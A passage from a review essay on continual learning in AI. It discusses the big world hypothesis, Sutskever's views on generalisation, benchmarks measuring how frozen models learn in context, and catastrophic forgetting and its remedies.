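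One possible repair is to let the predictor produce several representations from the same context. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) does this by adding a random variable, and still never reconstructs the input. *Var-JEPA* (2026) instead reinterprets JEPA as a probabilistic generative model and puts reconstruction back in. If that reinterpretation is right, LeCun's sharp distinction between JEPA and generative models is largely a matter of presentation.

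LeCun's argument therefore seems strong for video and weak for text, since a person describing a street in words already omits details like the leaves. The argument also has less to do with incremental learning than its place in this debate suggests. Predicting representations changes what a network learns from its data, but doesn't ensure that the network keeps learning after release. The image JEPA that Dinh and Vo trained is itself a Transformer, and *JEPA-WAM* (2026), a robot system, uses V-JEPA 2.1 with frozen weights, just as a chatbot uses a frozen language model.

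### The big world hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to that stop. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximation of it always needs updating. Sutton thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, and he calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake". He also thinks catastrophic forgetting can be cured with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a training method he helped develop.

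Javed gave a more technical version of this argument in a talk described in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023). He said that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy or the best estimate of future reward.

An example shows why this would favour continual learning even in a world whose rules never change. Suppose the temperature in a town follows the same smooth cycle every year, between 0 and 20 degrees, and a learner can store only one number as its forecast. The best fixed number is 10, which is off by about 6.4 degrees on average. A learner that replaces its number each day with the latest temperature is never off by more than about 0.2 degrees. A learner with room for the whole yearly cycle could store it once and never revise it, so the case for constant revision depends on the learner being too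 small for its problem.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, try to make every learner too small by definition. They treat the world as an unlimited computer and the agent as a finite program running inside it. Their illustration is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid in which the next colour of each cell depends on its eight neighbours. A finite patch of such a grid can hold an agent, but the grid around it is always bigger. They then define a quantity called interactivity:

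I = K(future) − K(future | past)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's behaviour, meaning everything it perceives and does over a period of time. In the second term, the program also gets the agent's past behaviour as input. An agent that repeats itself scores low because its future is simple. One that acts at random also scores low because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past.

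No program can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues measure their learning agents' prediction errors instead. They take the errors a frozen copy of the agent's predictor would make and subtract the errors the predictor makes while it keeps learning. They prove that an agent trying to maximise this difference is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could have.

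The second half of that theorem is almost true by definition. An agent that has stopped learning is the same as its frozen copy, so the difference is zero. The theorem shows that a coherent objective exists for which learning should never end, but it doesn't show that bookkeeping or programming has such an objective. Lewandowski and colleagues call the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt speculative.

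None of this counts against large models. The same paper proves that the highest interactivity an agent can reach depends on its capacity, and it criticises earlier versions of the hypothesis for imposing limits that would reduce the benefit of scale. In its experiments, an agent observed only its own actions and had to keep choosing actions that were learnable but that it had not yet learned. Linear networks managed this, and did better as they got wider and especially deeper. Networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear component, broke down. This is a reason for concern about nonlinear networks, but the experiments included no Transformers, and linear networks are much too limited to replace them. Oak Lab itself is aiming for a trillion parameters running on 20 watts.

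The hypothesis counts against a model that stays fixed while its world outgrows it, but what counts as fixed is unclear. In the formal version, the agent's internal state includes anything it updates, so a frozen language model with a growing file of notes is still updating part of its state. A company that releases a new model every few months is also revising its approximation, though slowly and in the same way for every customer. The hypothesis gives a reason to keep learning, but leaves open whether the learning has to happen in the weights.

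### Can imitation produce a learner?

Some critics of language models argue that human-like learning requires a different kind of learner. They start by distinguishing two learning algorithms that are easy to confuse, the one that trains a Transformer to imitate and the one inside whatever the Transformer is imitating.

A deep Q-network, a program from 2013, learns to play Atari games starting from random weights. If a Transformer were trained to predict the network's moves over a million steps as it got better at Breakout, and its weights were then frozen, it might imitate a beginner or an expert well. But to imitate the improvement, the Transformer would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight changes using only its temporary internal state. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search through all possible programs and find the Q-network's learning algorithm itself,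 while training a Transformer finds only the weights that bring that Transformer closest to the recorded behavior.

A model can imitate both people who know category theory and people who don't, because its pretraining text comes from both. The critics argue that this doesn't show it can change over years the way a person does while building a field that has no textbooks yet. A group of talented people sealed off from the world for a century would develop new sciences, but the critics doubt that frozen models would, however many notes they took, because notes preserve information but don't supply new ways of thinking.

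Supporters of current models reply that in-context learning can reproduce the effect of a few weight updates, and perhaps approximates ideal statistical inference more generally. Critics accept that it can reproduce a few updates but doubt that it can reproduce millions. Researchers have tried a direct approach called algorithm distillation, which trains Transformers on the histories of reinforcement learners as they improve, but the critics are wary of taking its results at face value.

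Current models also do more than imitate. Their training ends with reinforcement learning, which can find solutions that no person wrote down. This weakens the argument as a claim about what models can know, but less so as a claim about learning on the job, because the weights still stay fixed after training.

The best reply, I think, comes from ordinary computers. 

A processor's circuits never change, yet it can run any learning program if it has enough memory. A frozen model with tools could likewise write code that trains another network, or turn its recent experience into training data for a new version of itself. The critics correctly answer that the learning would then come from the training code and not from imitation, but this narrows their argument. The second camp wants to combine a language model with a training loop, and the argument gives no reason to think that this must fail.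 The argument is stronger against the first camp, but it relies on an intuition about how much a frozen network can do with a long context, and nobody has proved where that limit lies.

### Sutskever's claim about generalisation

Unfreezing the weights would achieve little if every new lesson took thousands of examples. Ilya Sutskever thinks this need for so many examples is the deeper problem. In *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he told Patel it was obvious that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

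Sutskever bases his case partly on the gap between models' test scores and their everyday behaviour. A model that scores highly on hard coding tests can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when the user complains. He suspects that companies design their reinforcement learning environments with the tests in mind. If models generalised well, this would do little harm, because practising for the tests would improve their other work too.

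Sutskever compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Patel objected that pretraining might be those 10,000 hours, for free. Sutskever replied that nothing in human life really corresponds to pretraining. He said a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but understands it more deeply.

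Sutskever accepts that evolution partly explains why people learn so quickly. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so a teenager who learns to drive in ten hours starts with a great deal of inherited help. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. If people also learn those quickly and reliably, he argues, they may have "better machine learning, period".

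That inference has a gap, because evolution could have given us general abilities that we now use for mathematics and programming, such as handling sequences, spatial relations and other people's intentions. In that case, a good starting point would still explain much of the difference, and a developer might be able to supply one through pretraining. The student analogy has a similar gap, because it leaves out what the second student had learned before those 100 hours.

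Sutskever's own suggestion is a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. Current reinforcement learning often gives feedback only after the answer is finished. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a learner driver can tell that a turn was clumsy without an instructor. Sutskever thinks emotions may do part of this job in people. He describes a man who lost his emotions to brain damage and could still solve puzzles but took hours to choose his socks. But he also says a value function only speeds up what reinforcement learning could do without one, so it can't be the whole answer.

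Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, though he agrees it would make a difference. His company, Safe Superintelligence, instead aims to build something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it. Building such a learner doesn't necessarily require abandoning neural networks or even Transformers. When Patel mentioned that value functions might be hard to train, Sutskever accused him of lacking faith in deep learning.

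Sutskever gives no measurement of generalisation in the interview, and rising test scores can't show how well models generalise, because each new model has also had more practice. A fair comparison would give people and models the same small amount of practice at an unfamiliar task and then test them on related problems. Sutskever says he has ideas about the principle that makes people better at generalising but can't discuss them. He adds that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make this ability harder to copy.

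## Whether learning within the context window is enough

In 2026 several teams began to measure how much a model with fixed weights improves at a job with practice. The models improve, but by much less than the tasks allow, and a good part of the benefit is a faster start.

### Four ways to carry experience forward

A frozen model can use its past experience only if the agent harness puts that experience back into the context window. The simplest method is to keep the full history. Every question, action, result and score stays in the window, and the model processes all of it before each new step. Nothing is lost until the window fills up, but each step takes more computation than the last, and the model has to find the relevant part. Old material can also hurt performance. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) points out that tasks sharing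 a prompt can help or interfere with each other, and that earlier tasks can make later results worse even though the weights don't change.

Written notes are shorter and take less computation to process, but they include only what the model selects. For example, a model that finds prices stored in cents might write "divide prices by 100" without noting that it checked only one table.

With retrieval, as in products with a "memory" feature, the harness brings back only the stored memories that most resemble the current situation, so the store can grow far larger than the context window. But the search can miss a memory the model needs. For example, the model may need a memory about price formats to answer a question about refunds, but the two may not be similar enough for the search to find it.

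Compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary when the window is nearly full, and after several rounds the model is summarising its own earlier summaries. It can continue the same work, but it has to discard details before it is clear which ones later tasks will require.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives a general formula for learning that covers all four methods when the weights are fixed:

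(θ, sₙ₊₁) = U(θ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ represents the weights, which do not change, s is the information the harness holds, e is the latest experience, and U is the procedure that updates s. Anything the system learns must therefore be stored in s.

### Six jobs with something to discover

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on six tasks, each a series of related problems. The problems in a series share a hidden structure that a model can't know from pretraining but can work out as it goes.

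| Task | Problems | What a learner can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | 19 | How a shared codebase is organised |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones |
| Estimating patient survival | 20 | How studies with different definitions and codes fit together |
| Querying a database | 40 | What the tables and columns mean |
| Playing poker | 120 | The weaknesses of an opponent with a fixed strategy |
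| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How sales grow at particular stores |

In the database task, an agent answers questions about Amazon product reviews. The designers gave the tables and columns obscure names, such as "vrf" for whether a purchase was verified, and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those 15 it doesn't use. If it needs 12 queries for one question and 3 for a later one, its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

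Halfway through, the designers rename tables and change column formats, so the agent has to notice that some of its knowledge is now wrong and relearn it. In the radio task, more transmitters become active in each of three stages, but the earlier ones still count, so the agent only has to add to its map.

Two or three specialists reviewed each task to check that it resembled real work and that experience ought to help.

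To measure each system's gain, Asawa and colleagues compared its scores with those of a copy whose memory they erased before every problem. Since some systems start closer to the maximum score than others, they divided the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum − score without)

Suppose a system averages 0.55 out of 1 with experience and 0.40 without. Its normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. A stronger system that rises from 0.80 to 0.85 also gets 25%, although its raw improvement is only a third as large.

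A gain of 100% is probably impossible on some of these tasks. Even an ideal learner would need a few queries to learn the structure of an unfamiliar database. In the radio task, the scoring program counts all 13 channels from the first scan, although some hardly transmit until the last stage. A human score would be a better comparison, but Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard page lists human testing as still in progress. We therefore can't conclude that a system with a normalised gain of 25% learned a quarter of what a person would.

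### Plain history against memory systems

The best system used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and simply kept the full history. Its normalised gain was 25.4%. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals. Mem0 retrieves ten memories at a time, and ACE keeps a "playbook" of lessons that it revises after every problem. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that compact their history as it grows.

| Method | Model | Normalised gain (%) | Cost ($) |
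|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 49.6 |
| Notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 31.5 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 27.2 |
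| Notes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | 13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 62.8 |
| Notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 15.2 |

All twelve systems did better with experience than without it, so frozen models do learn something during use.

Asawa and colleagues also conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems, but their results only partly support this. Full history clearly beat notes with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. However, with GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as full history, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, notes did slightly better. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, whose figures differ somewhat from the paper's, Mem0 scores 22.4% with GPT-5.4, compared with 18.9% for full history, and Claude Code ties with the best full-history system at 24.1%. No memory system had a consistent advantage over keeping everything, but the series were fairly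 short, and keeping everything would be impossible over months of work.

The error bars are wide. The interval for GPT-5.4 with full history runs from 11% to 29%, which overlaps with those of most other systems. It covers only the variation between repeated runs of the same six tasks, so it doesn't account for how the ranking might change with different tasks.

The best system learned mainly on half of the tasks. It clearly improved with experience in sales forecasting and radio monitoring. It also gained on the database task, but much of that gain arose because the memoryless version it was compared with often scored zero. On the software, poker and patient survival tasks, it scored nearly the same with and without experience. Large gains are still possible on particular tasks, since Claude Code reached 65.1% on sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database.

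A system can also learn a fair amount and still score poorly. The notes system with Sonnet 4.6 gained 18.2%, but it started from such a low score that its average was barely above that of GPT-5.4 with no memory.

### How the learning goes wrong

In many failures, an agent formed a wrong idea about the database in the first few questions and kept acting on it, even when feedback showed that its answers were incorrect. Agents also gave too much weight to the latest problems and too little to older ones that were still relevant.

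Memory systems sometimes made this worse by turning a chance observation into a general rule and supplying that rule for later problems. A full history can mislead a model in the same way, but it keeps the original observation, which the model can recheck, while a short note may preserve only the wrong conclusion.

No system learned much from the patient survival studies. The data in these studies contain misleading correlations, as real medical data often do, and the systems seem to have relied on these correlations. The specialists who reviewed the task thought its structure could be learned.

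Asawa and colleagues divided each system's gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after a change, such as the first question after the database migration, when the agent has only its earlier knowledge. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, when the agent can also learn from feedback about the new situation. This plasticity involves using the context, unlike the plasticity lost in continued training, which involves the weights.

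Sonnet 4.6 with notes learned most stably but adapted less well to new information. Full history and Claude Code adapted fastest. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history had almost no stability, so most of their gain came from repeated exposure to one version of a task and vanished when the task changed. A plausible explanation is that writing notes makes a model state lessons in a general form, which is more likely to still apply after the task changes, while a full history is better for picking up details. The evidence for this is thin, because the stability figures rest on few problems. The database task has only one changeover per run, and the radio task has two.

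### A claim of human-like memory

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a more favourable view of the context window in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*. People usually remember material better when they spread out their practice than when they do it all at once. The researchers tested whether the same holds for language models, using Markov chains, which are random sequences where each symbol depends only on the one before. They put examples from several chains in one prompt and varied how the practice on each chain was spaced. Some models retained what they had learned best at an intermediate spacing, as people often do.

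The study also measured how closely each model's pattern of retention matched the human one. Mamba and RWKV, which compress the past into a running state instead of attending to every earlier token, had particularly human-like patterns and retained less than the Transformers did.

The title therefore overstates what the experiment shows. A model that forgets at a human-like rate can still learn less well than one whose memory is nothing like ours. Learning the statistics of an artificial sequence is also very different from learning a job, where the hard part is often noticing which past experience matters. The result does suggest an easy improvement, since a harness could rearrange old examples in the prompt without changing the weights.

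### Six hundred levels of professional work

In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Continual Learning Bench still listed the original twelve systems, none of which used a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. *Continual Learning Exam*, from October, covers eleven newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, in 17 combinations of model and harness.

More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupations. Each task is a ladder of five assignments, or levels, for a total of 600. In one ladder, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old version of an open-source processor core. It must find out which later bug fixes affect the chip, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes to the old core, check the result for security problems and write a notice for customers. Each assignment draws on the earlier ones.

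An agent has to pass each level of a ladder to reach the next. If it fails a level, it moves to another ladder, and the levels it didn't reach count as failures. It can carry notes and skills between ladders, but its weights stay fixed.

Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, did best. With one submission per level, it passed 42.2% of the 600 levels. When it got feedback on a failed submission and could try once more, it passed 47.7% and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3%).

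These figures don't show how much Opus 5 learned. An agent that learned nothing and had a three-in-four chance of passing any level it reached would complete the first level 75% of the time, the first two 56% of the time and all five 24% of the time. Over the whole exam, it would pass about 46% of the levels. Those numbers are close to the real ones, so the exam can't distinguish such an agent from one that learns. Opus 5 may still have learned something, since later levels have longer checklists and a steady pass rate on harder work could be a sign of learning.

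To separate learning from prior ability, the researchers would have to rerun the same agent, erasing its memory before each task. They acknowledge this but didn't do it. Even that comparison would measure only what the agent carries from one ladder to the next. Within a ladder, earlier files and application records stay in place, so an agent could build on its previous work by opening a folder, without remembering anything.

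The improvement from 42.2% to 47.7% combines the effect of feedback with the effect of a second attempt, so it does not measure learning over time either. Sixteen of the 17 combinations passed more levels under the second arrangement, with a median rise of 5.3 percentage points. Both combinations that used Qwen3.8-Max improved on the first three levels but did not complete more of the later ones.

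The grading adds some uncertainty. A language model grades the submissions, and it agreed with human graders on 96.9% of checklist items. But a level has about 27 items on average, and the agent must satisfy every one to pass. If the grader's errors were spread at random, more than half of the levels would contain at least one error. Errors probably cluster in certain items, and many wouldn't change whether the agent passes, but agreement on whole levels could still be well below 97%.

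The exam is more informative about harnesses. The researchers ran the same six models in two of them. With feedback and a second attempt, the models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. The software around a model can therefore make a big difference even when the weights stay the same. Better memory may be part of the reason, but so may better handling of files and tools.

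### A faster start, but seldom a better result

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison for machine-learning research. The researchers gave five agents series of three to five related problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. The agents wrote code, ran experiments and submitted solutions, which the researchers scored on hidden data. A persistent agent kept its conversation and files from one problem to the next, while a reset agent started each problem with a new conversation and an empty workspace.

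In one series, the data have 150 columns, and each problem depends on three columns from the same pool of eight. An agent that identifies the pool early can do much less searching later, though it still has to find the right three columns for each problem.

The table shows each agent's average final score when reset, on a scale of 0 to 100, and how many points persistence added. The search score is the average, over the whole time limit, of the best result the agent has found so far, so an agent scores higher if it finds good solutions early.

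| Agent | Final score when reset | Change in first solution | Change in search score | Change in final solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents had higher search scores with persistence, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better solutions. Persistent agents led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points by the deadline.

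Most of the benefit came from producing a first working solution sooner, by about nine minutes for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6. Qin and colleagues also measured how much each agent improved after its first working solution, and all five improved slightly less with persistence. This comparison is a little biased against persistence, because an agent with a better first solution has less left to improve. Still, it gives no sign that the agents had become better at research in general.

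A faster start can be valuable. New employees also spend much of their early time finding files and getting tools to work, and a company that pays by the hour would save money if this took less time. Some evidence suggests that the benefit is larger after the first problem. In the artificial data series, where the researchers controlled what the problems had in common, four of the five agents had a larger search advantage on every later problem than on the first.

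The smaller differences are unreliable, however. Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once. When they repeated the GPT-5.6-Sol comparison three times, the change in its search score varied by up to 7.1 points, more than its average gain of 6.1 points. Variation of that size is too small to explain the results for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6, but it might explain those for the GPT models.

Another experiment tested written notes on their own. Every agent started each problem afresh. Some received cards written in earlier sessions, which listed findings, the evidence for them and when they might fail. For comparison, others received cards from an unrelated series or no cards. The experiment closely resembles Patel's saxophone example, though data analysis should suit notes much better than music does.

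Relevant cards improved the first solution for three of the four agents tested, but they slowed the same three down afterwards and didn't reliably improve the final solution. With Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and unrelated cards raised the final score by about the same amount compared with no cards, so the specific findings on the cards can't explain the improvement. General research habits or a longer prompt might. In one case, very specific cards led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of model. The test used a single series about energy systems, so it is a poor basis for dismissing notes altogether, but it shows that a careful record of relevant experience isn't enough to make an agent better at a job.

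### When old experience is useful

How much an agent gains from memory also depends on how its tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) compared ordinary series of tasks with series built so that earlier solutions, evidence or procedures would be useful later. It tested several memory designs on coding, online research and language tasks. The designs were hard to tell apart on the ordinary series, but their ability to learn differed more clearly on the purpose-built ones. On ordinary series and on new tasks outside the series, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made agents perform worse.

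A benchmark whose tasks have little in common will therefore understate what an agent can learn, while one designed around reuse may overstate what it would learn at work. Real jobs include both related and unrelated tasks, and part of the skill is recognising which kind has come up. *ContinualSkillBench*, with 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains, also found that working through tasks in sequence generally helped, though the benefit varied widely across models and domains. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to agents that act in a physical setting.

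### Do stronger models gain more?

In the evidence so far, more capable models have mostly gained less from their experience than less capable ones, though they should gain more if scale is going to solve the problem. On Continual Learning Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with full history and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4%, although their intervals overlap. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2% and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%, and those intervals don't overlap. In the research tasks, Opus 5 had smaller gains than Sonnet 4.6 in both its first and final solutions, as did GPT-5.6-Sol compared with GPT-5.4.

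Qin and colleagues suggest that stronger models have less room to improve because they already do well without experience. This may be part of the explanation. Their test data contain noise that no model can predict, so the best achievable score could be well below 100, and Opus 5 may already have been near it. But GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 had almost as much room as Sonnet 4.6, and their final solutions hardly improved. Continual Learning Bench divides each model's gain by its room for improvement, which should remove much of the effect, and the stronger models still didn't score higher on this measure.

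A stronger model may be more confident in its usual approach and make less use of what it has just observed. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. The comparisons involve only a few commercial models, which differ in training and surrounding software as well as capability. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would need to train models of several sizes in the same way and measure their gains on the same tasks.

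Supporters of scaling can also point out that a model can gain little from memory and still perform well. Opus 5 without memory reached 79.9 on the research problems, while Sonnet 4.6 with memory averaged about 78. An employer might reasonably prefer Opus 5 even though it learned less. Its advantage would matter less in a job where most of the necessary knowledge exists only inside the firm.

None of these studies shows that changing the weights would work better. Asawa and colleagues, Qin and colleagues, and Continual Learning Exam tested only systems that keep their experience outside the weights. The second camp's proposal to train a model on its own recent experience has therefore not been directly compared with such systems on these tasks. It would have to outperform simply giving the model the full history in its context window, without damaging what the model already knows.

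## Whether scale prevents forgetting and loss of plasticity

Training a model on its own recent experience can cause catastrophic forgetting and, after a long series of updates on new material, loss of plasticity. In most experiments, larger models show less of both, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and the longest tests used small models.

### Two tasks and two weights

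A network with two weights is enough to show how forgetting happens. For an input (x₁, x₂), its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input (1, 0) should produce 1. In task B, the input (1, 1) should produce 0.

Suppose training on A has left the weights at (1, 0). The output for A is 1, which is correct, but the output for B is also 1 and should be 0. The model is then trained on B alone, with half the squared error as the loss. The gradient is (w₁ + w₂) × (1, 1), so both weights fall by the same amount at every step. They stop at (0.5, −0.5), where the output for B is 0. The output for A has fallen to 0.5.

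The network had enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (1, −1) solve both A and B. Training on B doesn't find these weights because B's data contain no evidence that A depends on w₁ and not on w₂. Gradient descent goes to the nearest solution for B, which worsens performance on A.

How much one task damages another depends on how far their gradients overlap. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, derive the effect of a single training step of size η on task B. For a small step it is roughly

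change in A's loss ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two losses, and the dot is their inner product. (The exact version takes g_A at a point partway along the step, which matters at the start of the example, where A's gradient is still zero.) A step on B raises A's loss if the gradients point in opposing directions and barely changes it if they are at right angles. In the example, the gradients lie along the two inputs, which are 45 degrees apart. If B's input were (0, 1), training on B would change only w₂ and the network would forget nothing.

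Larger networks have more room for gradients that barely overlap. Two random directions in a plane often overlap substantially, but in 10,000 dimensions they are nearly perpendicular, with the cosine of the angle between them typically around 0.01. Real gradients aren't random, though, so researchers have to measure the overlap.

### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989. It counted against neural networks as models of the mind, because children don't forget addition when they start learning multiplication. The problem also helped motivate a theory of human memory, as the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen recounts in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* In that theory, the hippocampus stores an experience quickly, and the cortex then learns it gradually, mixed with other experiences.

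The machine equivalent is replay, in which the training program keeps some old examples and mixes them with the new ones. In the two-weight network, training on B gives (0.5, −0.5). Going back to A corrects w₁ and gives (1, −0.5), and another round on B gives (0.75, −0.75). The error on A after each round on B is half what it was after the previous round (0.5, 0.25, 0.125), and the weights approach (1, −1), because each return to A supplies the information that B's data lack.

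Mirzadeh and colleagues call replay perhaps the strongest family of remedies. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that including even 1% of pretraining data in the fine-tuning mixture reduces forgetting. But replay requires access to the old data. Companies that fine-tune somebody else's model rarely have it, and a system that learns for years must either store more and more data or choose what to discard.

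Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, protects the weights instead. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on A. Fᵢ, an entry of the Fisher information, measures how strongly a small change in that weight affects the network's predictions on A, and λ sets how strongly the penalty protects A. In the example, the output for A depends only on w₁, so F is (1, 0). The penalty therefore holds w₁ at 1 but lets w₂ move freely, and training on B now ends at (1, −1), which solves both tasks.

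The method does worse if the tasks come in the other order. Suppose the weights start at (0, 0), which already solves B, and the network then learns A. B depends on both weights, so F is (1, 1) and the formula penalizes changes to both. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount would not harm B, but the formula can't account for this because it treats each weight separately. With λ = 1, training ends at (0.5, 0), and both outputs are off by 0.5.

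Real networks have billions of weights that depend on each other in this way. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that such penalties work well for a few tasks, but that the importance of each weight drifts as tasks accumulate. Computing F also requires some of the old data, at least once. Other methods add new modules for each task and leave the old ones unchanged. This prevents forgetting entirely, but the network grows with every task.

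### Width and pretraining

Mirzadeh and colleagues then tested whether a network's shape could reduce forgetting without any of these remedies. They trained image classifiers on five digit-recognition tasks in a row, rotating the digits further each time, up to 90 degrees. They measured forgetting as a task's best accuracy minus its accuracy at the end. Widening the network from 32 to 2,048 units per layer cut average forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 percentage points. On a series of 20 tasks with photographs, making a network eight times as wide cut average forgetting from 37.3 to 29.4 points.

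In the wider networks, the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular and had more entries near zero, and the weights moved less during training. Extra depth didn't help. Of two networks with about 3.6 million parameters each, the 28-layer one forgot 36.2 points and the wider 10-layer one forgot 29.4.

These gains are modest for the number of parameters they require. The widest digit network has about 220 times as many parameters as the narrowest, but it still ended with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 94% when it trained on all five tasks together. The narrow network could get a comparable benefit by storing 125 or 250 old examples for replay. The benefit of scale may also depend on short training, since *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites evidence that longer training can eliminate it.

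Scale helps more when a model is pretrained. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) cites a finding by Ramasesh and colleagues that pretrained models forget less as they get larger, perhaps because their internal representations overlap less. Mehta and colleagues offered another explanation, that pretraining leaves the weights in a flat region of the loss, where a given change to the weights does less harm. In one study cited in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, scale helped pretrained models but not networks trained from scratch. This is encouraging for the second camp, which would start from pretrained models.

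Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that reduced interference also explains much of what larger models gain during pretraining itself. They begin with a simple linear network that learns several tasks at once, and prove that a network with N hidden units does best by keeping the N features with the highest utility:

u = π × λ

A feature's utility is πλ, where π is how often its task appears and λ is how much the feature contributes to solving that task. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and the features of each have λ values of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with four units therefore uses all of them for the common task. It may learn the rare feature briefly, but the next batches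 of common data overwrite it. With a fifth unit, the network can keep the rare feature.

Huang and colleagues trained OLMo networks with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks, such as learning an arbitrary ordering of 100 tokens. When examples of a task were rarest, only the larger models learned it. With the total number of examples fixed, models learned worse when the examples came in widely spaced batches, because more training on ordinary text between batches undid more of what they had learned. Among the neurons most involved in the ordering task, the cosine similarity between the task's gradient and the ordinary text's gradient averaged 0.10 in a 20-million-parameter model and less than 0.0001 in a 1-billion-parameter model.

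Larger models can thus retain a lesson until it next comes up. In this experiment every lesson came up again, so the training data itself provided replay. A lesson from one afternoon at a firm might never recur, in which case the model would get no such replay.

### Forgetting in large language models

Experiments that teach an already trained language model something new have had less consistent results. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained Pythia models, a family of open models in many sizes, on 40 million tokens of Korean without replay. Afterwards, the loss on English and code had risen by 0.66 in the 410-million-parameter model, 0.47 in the 1.4-billion model and 0.10 in the 12-billion model.

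Even an increase of 0.10 in loss is not trivial. Chinchilla's finite size, at 70 billion parameters, adds about 0.08 to its loss, although on different text. The comparison across model sizes also favors the large models, because all of them saw the same amount of Korean, and 40 million tokens is very little training per parameter for a 12-billion-parameter network. When Han and colleagues continued training to 160 million tokens, the increase in loss grew from 0.24 to 0.31 at 6.9 billion parameters and from 0.04 to 0.08 at 12 billion. They call forgetting at this scale "deferred rather than absent", which is fair, though four times as much training at most roughly doubled the increase.

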